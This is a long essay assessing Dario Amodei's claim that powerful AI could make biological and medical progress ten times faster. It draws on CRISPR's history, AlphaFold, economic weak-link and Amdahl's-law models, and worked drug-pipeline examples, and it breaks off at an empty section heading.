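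Aguirre doubts that anyone needs the million copies. He would rather use AI to help the millions of talented people who already exist, and he admits that cures for all diseases would then take longer. He calls this "a real cost" but does not estimate the delay. It could range from a few years to most of the century that Amodei hopes to compress into a decade.

Amodei does not estimate how much of the tenfold speedup depends on autonomy either. He defines powerful AI as having all six properties and then guesses how much faster biology would go. His examples are evidence for the value of different properties, and AlphaFold's success is evidence only for the value of skill. He gives no figure for an AI that had the same knowledge and speed but left the choice of experiments to biologists, so the effect of autonomy can't be separated from the rest.

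## The argument that more intelligence would speed up biology tenfold

Amodei's figure of ten depends on a particular view of how biology advances. His argument has five premises:

1. Biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, and these discoveries together drive more than half of progress in biology.
2. The "returns to intelligence" are high for these discoveries, meaning that more or better thinking would speed them up a lot. With many more talented, creative researchers, they could come at least ten times as often.
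3. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI would supply the missing talent.
5. Nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries.

Amodei gives three pieces of evidence that returns to intelligence are high. A tiny number of researchers make the major discoveries, "often the same people repeatedly", which suggests skill rather than luck. Biologists could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. His example is CRISPR, which was delayed by 25 years. The successful projects were often small and neglected, which suggests ingenuity matters more than money.

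### How much depends on a few discoveries

Besides CRISPR and CAR-T, Amodei's list of major discoveries includes microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, the germ theory of disease and optogenetics, which uses light to make nerve cells fire. He quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who ranked new techniques ahead of new discoveries and new ideas as sources of scientific progress.

Biologists who disagree with Amodei about AI often agree with him about the value of tools. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct response to Amodei's essay, McCarty also wants more general-purpose methods but gives more credit to small improvements. More than 500,000 people work in life sciences research in the United States, so making a routine procedure such as copying DNA even 10% faster could save them millions of hours. A long series of improvements cut the cost of sequencing a human genome from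 $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, and it is hard to say how many "major discoveries" they amount to.

Nobody keeps an agreed count of major discoveries, and the number of scientific papers is a poor substitute. The economist Matt Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder* that scientists have strong incentives to publish, so if big discoveries became rarer, they might write more papers about small ones. Amodei's "more than half" is therefore his impression as a biologist, which he signals with the word "arguably".

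The forecast depends on how much of biology's progress comes from major discoveries. If they produce half of it and AI speeds up only those discoveries tenfold, progress as a whole becomes 5.5 times faster. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years would bring 27.5. A full tenfold speedup requires the other half to accelerate too, so Amodei's forecast relies heavily on his claim that everything else follows from the discoveries.

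### Whether the record shows a shortage of talent

Luck alone would rarely produce repeat discoverers. If 100 major discoveries were distributed at random among 100,000 biologists, the chance that anyone would make two would be about 5%. Yet Karl Deisseroth led the development of both optogenetics and CLARITY, a method for making brain tissue transparent that Amodei also mentions. Feng Zhang worked on optogenetics before he adapted CRISPR to edit human cells.

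But Zhang did his work on optogenetics as a student in Deisseroth's laboratory. A successful laboratory attracts money, equipment and gifted students, all of which make another success more likely. The blog Nintil describes a similar pattern in publishing, known as Lotka's law, in which only about one of every 100 scientists who publish at least one paper will publish ten. Either differences in talent or advantages that build up over a career could produce that pattern. If the advantages explain most of it, a million brilliant newcomers without laboratories would achieve less than Amodei expects.

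CRISPR's history supports him on this point, though not in the way he suggests. In *The Heroes of CRISPR*, Lander credits "a dozen or so" scientists and their collaborators. In his closing lessons, published by WBUR (2016), he notes that many did their most important work near the start of their careers, some before they were 30. They worked in places such as Alicante, Vilnius, a unit of the French defence ministry and a company that made bacterial cultures for food. They had few accumulated advantages, which makes talent a more plausible explanation for their success. But they did not make repeated discoveries either, and luck played a part. Francisco Mojica, the first to work out what CRISPR does, came across it because his local university was studying a microbe from the salt marshes near his home.

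The claim about small, neglected projects rests only on projects that succeeded. Most neglected ideas are probably neglected because they are wrong, and nobody lists the cheap projects that led nowhere. To show that ingenuity matters more than money, Amodei would need to compare how often cheap and expensive projects succeed, or how much they discover per dollar.

Cheap projects can also depend on expensive ones. Mojica could search for the meaning of CRISPR on an office computer because other people had paid to sequence the genomes he was searching. The French team that reached a similar conclusion used 61 samples of plague bacteria from an outbreak in Vietnam in the 1960s. Amodei's best reply is that these collections are now much larger, so anyone with the right question can use them at little cost. That is a good reason to expect some quick discoveries from AI, but it doesn't show that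 AI could make ten times as many discoveries every year once it has analyzed the existing data.

Past growth in the number of biologists gives a rough test of whether more researchers lead to more major discoveries. If that number has grown by 4% a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for researchers in general, it has multiplied by seven every 50 years. If biologists still make only about one major discovery a year, adding people has not helped much. Amodei does not say whether the rate used to be lower. He could reply that his argument is about exceptional talent, which most of the additional researchers lacked. He could also say that discoveries have become harder, so the field needed seven times as many people to maintain the same rate, but then AI would have to overcome the same growing difficulty.

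### Tyler Cowen's doubts

In a footnote, Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who worry that AI smarter than people might add very little. He doubts that either fully holds this view, and does not consider it crazy. Cowen later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when a system gets much more intelligence, its other constraints "become a lot more binding" and further intelligence is worth less. He suggested that a drug that would have taken 20 years might take 10, which would be a large gain but a twofold speedup rather than a tenfold one.

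In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that adding intelligence does not raise productivity dramatically. He told Patel that very successful people combine eight or nine strengths, including determination, and that such combinations are rare.

This is a weak objection to a claim about scientific discovery, because wages reflect what an employer gains from a worker, and someone who invents a method that thousands of laboratories use for free may earn little from it. Patel answered the point about other strengths by saying that AI systems would be conscientious as well as clever, and would work around the clock. He also noticed a tension in Cowen's position. Cowen thinks progress depends on the quality of the best people and institutions, but doubts that a huge increase in the number of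 excellent workers would achieve much.

Cowen is more persuasive about what happens after a discovery. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he writes, the limit would become how fast regulators approve them. That could be true even if Amodei is right that talent limits discovery.

### How much of CRISPR's 25-year delay was avoidable

The name CRISPR refers to short stretches of DNA that repeat at regular intervals in a microbe's genome. The "spacers" between the repeats are fragments of DNA from viruses and other invaders. The microbe keeps them as a record of past infections and uses them to recognise the same invader when it returns and cut up its DNA. Researchers later found that they could supply their own target sequence and make the system cut DNA wherever they chose.

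The 25 years from the first sighting to a gene-editing method fall into four periods:

| Period | What researchers did | What slowed them down |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1995 | A Japanese group and then Mojica noticed the repeats | Very little published DNA to compare them with |
| 1995–2003 | Mojica looked for the repeats' purpose | Incomplete databases, little money and poor software |
| 2003–2005 | Three groups linked CRISPR to immunity | Repeated rejections by journals |
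| 2005–2012 | Laboratories tested the idea, identified the parts and reprogrammed them | Experiments that built on one another |

More intelligence would have helped least at the beginning. Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera, in *The discovery of CRISPR in archaea and bacteria*, recall that very little sequence data was public before 1995, when researchers published the first complete genome of a free-living organism. Mojica had searched the databases for sequences that matched spacers, but found none until August 2003, when a spacer matched a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. According to Lander, he had checked 4,500 spacers by the end of that week, and only 88 resembled any known sequence. Two-thirds of the 88 matched viruses or other mobile DNA connected to the microbe that carried the spacer. With so few matches even in 2003, a much smarter biologist could easily have found none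 in 1993.

During the second period, better thinking and software could have saved time. Mojica copied out the spacers in a word processor and pasted them into a search program one by one. According to Future Crunch, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, has called it a bioinformatic discovery, meaning that it came from analysing sequences on a computer. An AI that checked every spacer against each new batch of published DNA would have found the first match as soon as the matching sequence appeared.

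The right idea also looks easier to spot in hindsight than it was. Biologists suggested that the repeats helped to regulate genes, repair DNA or divide copies of it between daughter cells, but all of these explanations were wrong. Early in his research, Mojica added extra repeats to a microbe and saw some of its cells die, which he took as a sign that the repeats helped to divide up the DNA. He and Rodriguez-Valera now think the microbe's immune system may have been attacking its own chromosome, but say they could not have guessed this at the time.

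Although the idea was correct, it failed its first test, when Mojica's group tried to demonstrate immunity in *E. coli* and got erratic results. Other researchers later found that a protein called H-NS usually keeps the bacterium's CRISPR system switched off. By coincidence, Mojica had studied H-NS as a young researcher in Oxford. Amodei expects AI to make connections like this one. A system that knew the whole field might have suggested that something was switching CRISPR off, but it would still have needed an experiment to find out whether H-NS was responsible.

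The delay in publishing had little to do with a lack of intelligence. Four journals rejected Mojica's paper, and funders had earlier turned down his grant applications. Amodei lists poor support from the scientific community as one reason discoveries come late, but better funding decisions could fix that without AI. An AI could at least spend a year thinking about an unpopular idea without a grant, although someone would still have to pay for the experiments.

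If better thinking had eliminated the whole delay between 1995 and 2005 but had not shortened the first eight years or the last seven, CRISPR gene editing would have taken 15 years instead of 25, which is 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with Amodei's forecast of ten times as many discoveries, which does not require each one to take a tenth of the time.

But the example supports a smaller backlog of missed discoveries than the "hundreds of these discoveries" Amodei thinks are waiting for smarter scientists. Assume, generously, that biologists could have made every major discovery 25 years earlier. At one discovery a year, about 25 would be waiting at any time, at most half of the 50 to 100 he expects within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. The rest would have to be discoveries that people would otherwise have missed for much longer, or ones that become possible only after AI has improved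 the tools. Amodei could plausibly argue that each new tool opens up several further discoveries, so the backlog would refill as AI worked through it, but then many of the discoveries would depend on earlier ones.

Amodei's own list includes an example of that dependence, since Mojica could not have explained CRISPR without genome sequencing. The steps within a discovery depend on each other even more. Lluís Montoliu and other geneticists could not have used the editing tool before someone understood the immune system it is based on, and Mètode's *The Nobel Prize that went by* argues that nothing Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier discovered makes sense without Mojica's findings ten years earlier. Still, optogenetics did not depend on CRISPR, and biologists were developing both in the same decade, so Amodei's claim that researchers could pursue many discoveries in parallel seems sound.

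### Whether AI would supply the right kind of talent

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, might not supply the missing talent. The discovery of CRISPR depended on people who would spend years on an odd pattern in an obscure microbe, and Lander thinks youth helped by making them more willing to take risks. A million copies of one model might all overlook the same oddity. Developers could try to prevent this by training groups of copies differently, as Amodei suggests for other reasons, but no one knows how well that would work.

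McCarty raises the more basic objection that inventions such as CRISPR ultimately come from a deeper understanding of how cells work, which requires experiments. Biologists often have to test whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* because they can't predict it. Even in this thoroughly studied bacterium, hundreds of genes have no known function. If McCarty is right, some of what is blamed on a shortage of talent is due to a shortage of facts, which would hold back clever newcomers too. Amodei answers that AI would also run the experiments. How much it could speed them up therefore matters as much as how clever it is.

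### From discoveries to medicines

Amodei extends his argument from making discoveries to treating patients by claiming that nearly everything else follows from the discoveries. The last half-century gives reason to doubt this claim. Biologists made dozens of major discoveries in that time, at his rate of one a year, but Jack Scannell, who named Eroom's law, told the newsletter Decoding Bio that the success rate of new drugs in human trials stayed flat despite molecular biology and machines that test huge numbers of compounds. He thinks people overestimate how much such tools raise the odds that a drug will be safe and effective.

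In a 2022 commentary that Nintil quotes, Scannell and his colleagues compare two searches for antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. Around 2000, their successors tested about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial molecules but found fewer useful drugs. The newer method was much faster, but its results were a poorer guide to what would happen in a living body.

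a16z's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled in ten years, while US approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology, but the approval figures can be checked against public records. Amodei has suggested that clinical trials might come to take a year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo responds that the biggest barriers to progress are "rarely a lack of intelligence".

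Amodei has a good reply, based partly on Scannell's own example. If drugs fail because laboratory tests predict so little about patients, a better test would be extremely valuable, and inventing one is the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind. He hopes AI will produce cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict much more accurately what will happen in people. A participant in Asterisk's discussion of drug development put the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and hoped to cut it to 70% by matching drugs to the right patients. That would give six times as many successes from the same number of candidates.

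Some major discoveries have also led directly to treatments. CAR-T is itself a therapy, and mRNA technology produced vaccines that worked well enough to pass their trials quickly. Amodei's claim is reasonable for these discoveries, but much less convincing for a better microscope, which might reveal the cause of a disease decades before anyone can treat it.

### What AlphaFold proves

Amodei's main evidence that AI can do what he describes is the success of AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, a related DeepMind system that designs proteins. They solved important problems far better than people had in decades of careful physical modelling. He calls this a "proof of principle", although "with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Fortune (2026) went further, calling AlphaFold the first "seismic proof" that AI could compress years of biological research into minutes.

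Part of the AlphaFold story does support Amodei's view that talent is scarce, because a small group with the right skills made a discovery that a large field had missed. Dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, had worked on protein prediction for decades. In 2018, a DeepMind team of about ten, most of them experts in machine learning, beat them all in a prediction contest with the first version of AlphaFold. In a commentary that year, quoted by Nintil, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi blamed the inefficiency of academic science and asked how it could have neglected such an important problem so badly.

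But the talent behind AlphaFold belonged to DeepMind's researchers, who chose the problem, designed the system and decided what to train it on. AlphaFold did not plan a research programme or invent a new kind of measurement, so its success can't show that a virtual biologist could do either.

AlphaFold also had unusually good material to learn from. Transformer, a publication about AI, explained in August 2026 that protein structure was among the most tractable problems in biology. Researchers had spent generations collecting protein shapes in a standard public database, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind knew what form the answer should take, and biologists could check predictions against real proteins. Cancer has no comparable database, and a cure could take many forms, from a pill to a living cell.

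AlphaFold made one step of drug development vastly faster, but the steps around it continued at much the same speed, so it did not transform drug development by itself. AlQuraishi expected little short-term effect even from the much better second version, because most of the cost of developing a drug comes later in the process.

AlphaFold is better evidence for the view that specialised tools could produce most of the benefits than it is for Amodei's view, because people used a system with almost no autonomy to make a Nobel-winning advance. This evidence is also limited, since it comes from a problem with plentiful data and a clear test. Amodei proposes a virtual biologist largely for problems that lack them.

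He also expects a general AI to help design more tools like AlphaFold. If the limit is a shortage of people who can recognise a suitable problem and build the right system for it, AI could do much more of that work. Each new tool would still need its own equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, which took biologists decades to fill.

### Where the argument needs a general agent

Amodei's claims about how few discoveries matter, and how independent they are, concern biology, and whether they are true does not depend on AI. His claim about returns to intelligence applies to thinking from any source. If it is right, better search software, a chatbot that knows every branch of biology, and more grants for young scientists should all speed up discovery.

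The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory that opened in 2022, shows what people can do with specialised models and flexible funding. In *Arc Discoveries*, its co-founder Patrick Collison describes three results it published within about a week. Its scientists used a model called Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that kill bacteria, then built the viruses and showed that they work. Another system designs antibodies with success rates of up to 22%, so a laboratory might test a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. The third result, a method called bridge editing, can change stretches of human DNA up to a million letters long. Arc's scientists found the natural mechanism behind it through a complex computer search. Collison is not a neutral judge of his own institute, and it is too early to call any of these a discovery on the scale of CRISPR. But they are new ways of altering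 living things, the category Amodei cares about most, and none needed a general agent.

The number of projects needed is a weaker reason for AI autonomy than it first appears. If only one project in 1,000 leads to a major discovery, ten discoveries a year would take 10,000 new projects a year. The United States alone has 50 times that many life scientists, so a person could lead every project, with AI supplying ideas and analysis. Amodei would object that most of these scientists lack the talent to recognise the best ideas, even when an AI suggests them. If so, medicine would benefit from letting AI choose the projects, which is a form of autonomy.

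An agent might also investigate questions nobody has thought to ask. The Japanese group that first reported the repeats in 1987 paid them little attention, and a chatbot would not have raised the subject unprompted. An agent with time to spare might have noticed the same pattern in distantly related microbes and kept looking for an explanation. But Mojica did ask the right question, and he spent ten years trying to answer it. A program that automatically compared his spacers with newly published DNA would have been enough to find the match as soon as the data allowed.

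## How scarce complements limit the gain from faster research

Better searching could have explained the CRISPR repeats sooner, but laboratories would still have needed years of experiments to turn the explanation into a way of editing genes. Amodei accepts that research needs more than thinking. He rejects both the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little because data or social factors limit progress. He instead uses the economic concept of marginal return, the benefit of adding one more unit of something. The marginal return to pilots is low for an air force that has run out of planes, because hiring another pilot gains it almost nothing. Amodei wants people to ask in the same way how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon.

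### Five things that thinking cannot replace

He lists five factors that can hold back even a very intelligent system, and suggests ways round most of them:

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | A possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals |
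| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them | Better instruments, such as a bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even powerful AI could not predict the paths of three orbiting bodies much further ahead, because small errors grow exponentially | Tools that measure or alter one part of a system precisely |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for trials, people's habits, and the fears that held back nuclear power | Better-run trials, or places that regulate them less heavily |
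| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir" | None |

Amodei thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and that all three are connected. So many chemical reactions in the body affect one another that it is hard to tell what caused what. He ran into this problem in his own research on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. The instruments produced plenty of data but did not record which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it had been, or whether the cell was about to divide, and no amount of intelligence can recover that missing information.

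Human constraints matter most once a treatment reaches clinical trials. Tyler Cowen considers these constraints more binding than Amodei does and so expects slower progress, according to Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but says that it later "increasingly routes around" them. He calls the speed and order of this change the key question, but his only answer is his overall guess of 5 to 10 years. That period has to cover both inventing the workarounds and using them. AI might design a bigger particle accelerator in a week, for example, but people would still have to dig the tunnel.

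Amodei doesn't think a still more intelligent system would escape these limits. In a 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which appears in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, he doubted that a "machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses, because in biology "you just have to try things". In chess or Go, extra intelligence keeps helping for much longer. A commenter on the essay's page on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but a forecast for the next ten years needs some reason to believe that such shortcuts exist and that AI would find them in time.

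### Why the weakest link matters so much

Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can do the other's job, and complements if each is of little use without the other. A robot and a technician who both fill test tubes are substitutes, while an idea for a drug and a trial to test it are complements. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking became 10% cheaper relative to experiments, and laboratories responded by using about 3% more thinking per experiment, the elasticity would be 0.3. When the elasticity is below one, the inputs are complements, and even an unlimited supply of one brings only a limited gain.

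Computers seem to fit this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, because the price of computing fell faster than firms increased their use of it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones built this idea into a "weak link" model of the economy. As machines take over some tasks, the products of those tasks become cheap, and people spend a larger share of their money on everything else. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". They found that the same could happen in research, where the few tasks left to people could prevent explosive growth even if machines did nearly all the work of producing new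 ideas.

Charles Jones, one of the two Joneses, has since worked out with Christopher Tonetti what it would be worth to do some tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy and the elasticity is σ, total output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. They put the cognitive work that AI might take over at a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

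The gain depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, the gain from cognitive work would be 50%. At 0.75, output would more than triple, and at 1 it would become infinite. Jones and Tonetti base their figure mainly on studies of how firms trade off workers against equipment, and laboratories may trade off thinking against experiments differently.

They also estimate that if American firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for additional tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. This suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving the machines that do already automated ones. But the estimate is shaky, because they relied on ChatGPT to judge how many tasks firms had automated by each date, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

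In their simulations, weak links delay the gains from AI for decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation much sooner, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Charles Jones considers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds that such disagreements arise largely because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint.

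Economic growth is an imperfect guide to medical progress. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI's benefits for health could matter more to people than its effect on total output. But the argument about weak links also applies to laboratories. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can do heavy statistical calculations very quickly, while people must still decide "what hypothesis to test". A general agent could take over that decision, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether a patient's cancer returned before they knew whether a treatment had failed.

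### What it would take to go ten times faster

Suppose AI makes some steps of a project k times as fast, and those steps used to take a share s of the total time. The other steps still take 1 − s, and the faster ones now take s/k. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A drug might need four years of work before human trials and eight years in them. If AI did the early work ten times as fast, s would be one-third and k would be 10, so the drug would take 8.4 years instead of 12, a speedup of 1.43. Even if the early work took no time, the speedup would be only 1.5. To make the whole project ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up steps that account for at least 90% of the project's time.

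The formula leaves out the money that automation saves. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that can move a fixed budget between tasks. In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Those tasks no longer slow the research, which becomes 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. Spending the savings on the remaining tasks multiplies the speed by 1.5 again, to 2.25 times the original. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because laboratories also need microscopes and centrifuges, research becomes only 1.44 times as fast. Even these figures may be too high for medicine. A laboratory can use its savings to hire more technicians, but that doesn't shorten a study that has to follow patients for eight years.

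The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that researchers now do. In the same example, infinitely capable AI would make research 4 times as fast if it took over a quarter of their tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. A tenfold gain would require it to take over slightly more than half. Jones concludes that if AI can't do that many, even Amodei's millions of geniuses won't achieve a tenfold gain. But if AI can do 80% of researchers' tasks, machines need to become only about ten times as productive to achieve it.

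The gain depends more on how many tasks AI can do than on how well it does them, but it is the same whether one general agent does all the tasks or fifty specialised tools such as AlphaFold share them. An agent has an advantage only in work that no tool can do, such as choosing a hypothesis or noticing that a project has gone wrong. Amodei is a little less sure of AI's ability to do such work. In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he was almost certain that AI would master tasks whose results are hard to verify, but that if he had any fundamental uncertainty, it was about those tasks. He gave "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR" as one example.

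Benjamin Jones has some evidence that bottlenecks in research are as strong as he assumes. With Mohammad Ahmadpoor, he studied how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In the typical field, the results fitted a harmonic average, which depends mostly on the lowest values. (The harmonic average of one and infinity is only two.) But a weak colleague may not hold back a project in the same way as a slow experiment. More informally, Jones (2026) notes in *AI in Research & Development* that statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to advance ten times as fast as it used to.

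He adds that the failure of any vital organ can be fatal, so a person's health is not the average of their organs' health. If AI cured cancer but made little progress on heart disease and dementia, people would live somewhat longer and then die of those. Doubling the human lifespan, as Amodei forecasts, would therefore require rapid progress on nearly every major disease and on ageing itself.

### Ten years of a drug pipeline

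Companies develop many drugs at once, so the number they finish per year (throughput) matters as well as the time each one takes from start to finish (latency). AI could raise throughput a lot while barely reducing latency. The following example uses invented round numbers to show what that would mean over the ten years of Amodei's forecast.

Before year 0, each drug takes four years to reach human trials and eight years to complete them, and new drugs arrive at a steady rate. In year 0, general agents begin doing the pre-trial work ten times as fast and start ten times as many projects. Trial capacity grows to match, and the same proportion of drugs succeeds as before.

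The first of the new drugs needs 0.4 years of early work and eight years of trials, so it arrives after 8.4 years. By then, all the drugs that companies were already developing in year 0, 12 years' worth at the old rate, have arrived too. During the remaining 1.6 years, drugs arrive at ten times the old rate, which adds another 16 years' worth. The total by year 10 is 28 years' worth, compared with 10 without AI.

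If trials took one year instead of eight, the first new drugs would arrive after 1.4 years. The remaining 8.6 years would add 86 years' worth of drugs at the old rate, for a total of 98. The table uses the same unit to repeat the calculation for specialised tools, assuming they make early research five times as fast and start five times as many projects.

| AI used before trials | 8-year trials, by year 5 | 8-year trials, by year 10 | 1-year trials, by year 5 | 1-year trials, by year 10 |
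|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Specialised tools (fivefold) | 5 | 18 | 28 | 53 |
| General agents (tenfold) | 5 | 28 | 48 | 98 |

The total of 98 nearly matches Amodei's century in a decade, but it depends on trials taking one year, which is close to his own assumption. If trials take eight years, close to today's median, the same tenfold improvement in early research produces less than a third as much.

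The advantage of agents over tools also depends on how long trials take. With eight-year trials, agents deliver no more drugs than tools in the first eight years, and only 10 more years' worth by year 10. With one-year trials, they deliver 45 more years' worth by year 10. In the long run, agents would produce drugs at twice the rate of tools in either case, because the example assumes they do twice as much early research. Slow trials only delay this advantage, but an eight-year delay takes up most of a ten-year forecast.

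Even without AI, shorter trials would raise the total from 10 to 17, almost as much as specialised tools achieve with eight-year trials. But this is a one-off gain from drugs leaving the queue sooner, and the rate of new drugs would then return to its old level.

The tenfold and fivefold gains are assumptions. If tools gave an eightfold gain instead of a fivefold one, agents would deliver only 4 more years' worth of drugs than tools when trials take eight years, and 18 more when trials take one year.

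Trial capacity matters even more. If companies could start only as many eight-year trials each year as before, agents and tools would both deliver 10 years' worth of drugs, the same as without AI. To run ten times as many trials, companies would need roughly ten times as many doctors, clinics and volunteers. Shorter trials would help. If companies started ten times as many trials but each lasted one year instead of eight, only a quarter more would be running at any moment. They would still have to recruit ten times as many volunteers each year, unless the trials were also smaller.

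A higher success rate could also nearly close the gap between tools and agents. If trials took eight years, tools that doubled a new drug's chance of passing them would deliver 24 years' worth of drugs by year 10, almost as many as agents that left the success rate unchanged. But companies that started ten times as many projects might have to pursue weaker ideas, in which case a larger share of their drugs would fail.

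The example counts drugs, so it ignores how much each one helps patients. If finding a cure for Alzheimer's required agents, they would be worth far more than one would guess from the totals.

### Whether agents could shorten the slow steps

The example assumes that AI does not change how long trials take. Amodei would dispute that, since he hopes for more effective drugs and more predictive laboratory tests. He thinks better tests will be especially important for drugs against ageing, which would otherwise take decades to assess. If agents could cut trials to one year and tools could not, agents would deliver 98 years' worth of drugs by year 10, compared with 18 for tools. Shorter trials would then be a much better reason to want agents than faster early research.

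The improvement would have to come early, though. If agents took five years to find a way to shorten trials, and trials already under way kept their original length, the total by year 10 would be 68 years' worth of drugs. If agents took eight years, it would be only 38.

Clinical trials could also be shortened without general AI agents. A drug with a large, obvious effect needs a shorter trial whether a person or an AI discovered it, and regulators can simplify their rules without AI. A specialised program that predicts from a blood sample how a disease will develop might also shorten trials.

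Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, explains why AI can make faster progress in software than in drug discovery. Almost every stage of software development happens on a computer, so AI can write, test and revise a program thousands of times. Drug developers have to test their work on living things. An accurate simulation of the human body would remove much of that difference by letting agents improve drugs the way they improve code. But building one would require detailed data on how patients respond to drugs, including kinds that no patient has ever taken. Much of that data would have to come from the slow trials that the simulation is supposed to replace.

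## Laboratory experiments, data and clinical trials

However fast an AI is, experiments still have to wait for cells to grow, and clinical trials for patients to respond. But researchers also lose time to tedious methods, missing data, lack of money and rules that slow their work, and AI could help more with some of these than others.

### Slow cells and tedious methods

McCarty thinks the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because it limits how many ideas anyone can test. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology involves cloning, in which researchers copy a piece of DNA, paste it into a loop and insert the loop into living cells. Each step takes between several hours and a day, and the whole procedure can take a week. Then the cells have to multiply. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. One *E. coli* cell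 could have a million descendants in seven hours, while a human cell would need almost three weeks.

Other delays are longer. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and the application may be rejected. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases researchers can't make the first useful measurement until the mice are old.

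Experiments are also expensive, and better AI could make the total cost higher. A DNA letter cost about $20 to make in 2000 and costs about $0.10 now, but the price has not fallen since 2020. To test a designed protein of 1,000 amino acids, a laboratory needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300. If an AI proposed 10,000 such proteins in an afternoon, the DNA alone for testing them would cost about $3 million.

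McCarty suggests that biologists could replace *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or find ways to copy DNA without cells. Either could save a day or two per experiment. He would also like DNA to become another 100 times cheaper. The non-profit E11 Bio hopes to make a comparable saving in brain research by mapping all the connections in a mouse's brain for under $100 million, a job that the Wellcome Trust expected to cost $10 billion and take 17 years. McCarty thinks people could remove these bottlenecks without AI, though probably more slowly.

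AI companies have begun to report gains of this kind. OpenAI says Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The model proposed reaction conditions, received the results and planned the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 conditions, making the protein cost 40% less. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Claude had helped researchers purify a protein particle in 90 minutes instead of about three days, according to 金融界's *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说，尚无完全由AI设计药物获批上市* (2026). Both companies were describing their own products, and each result concerns one procedure. Still, the purification became about 48 times faster without speeding up the underlying biology, which suggests that much laboratory time is avoidable.

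Troubleshooting is harder to automate. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques concluded that to find the problem, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there. An AI directing human technicians, as Amodei proposes, might have suspected contamination sooner, but it would still have needed one of them to look closely at the dish.

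Even a perfect experiment can produce a confusing result, because cells have backup systems. When scientists deleted Akt1, an important gene, in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the other 60% seemed entirely normal. Most methods also measure a cell at only one moment. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments, but McCarty argues that they first need far better measurements of real cells.

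### What AlphaFold had that cancer research lacks

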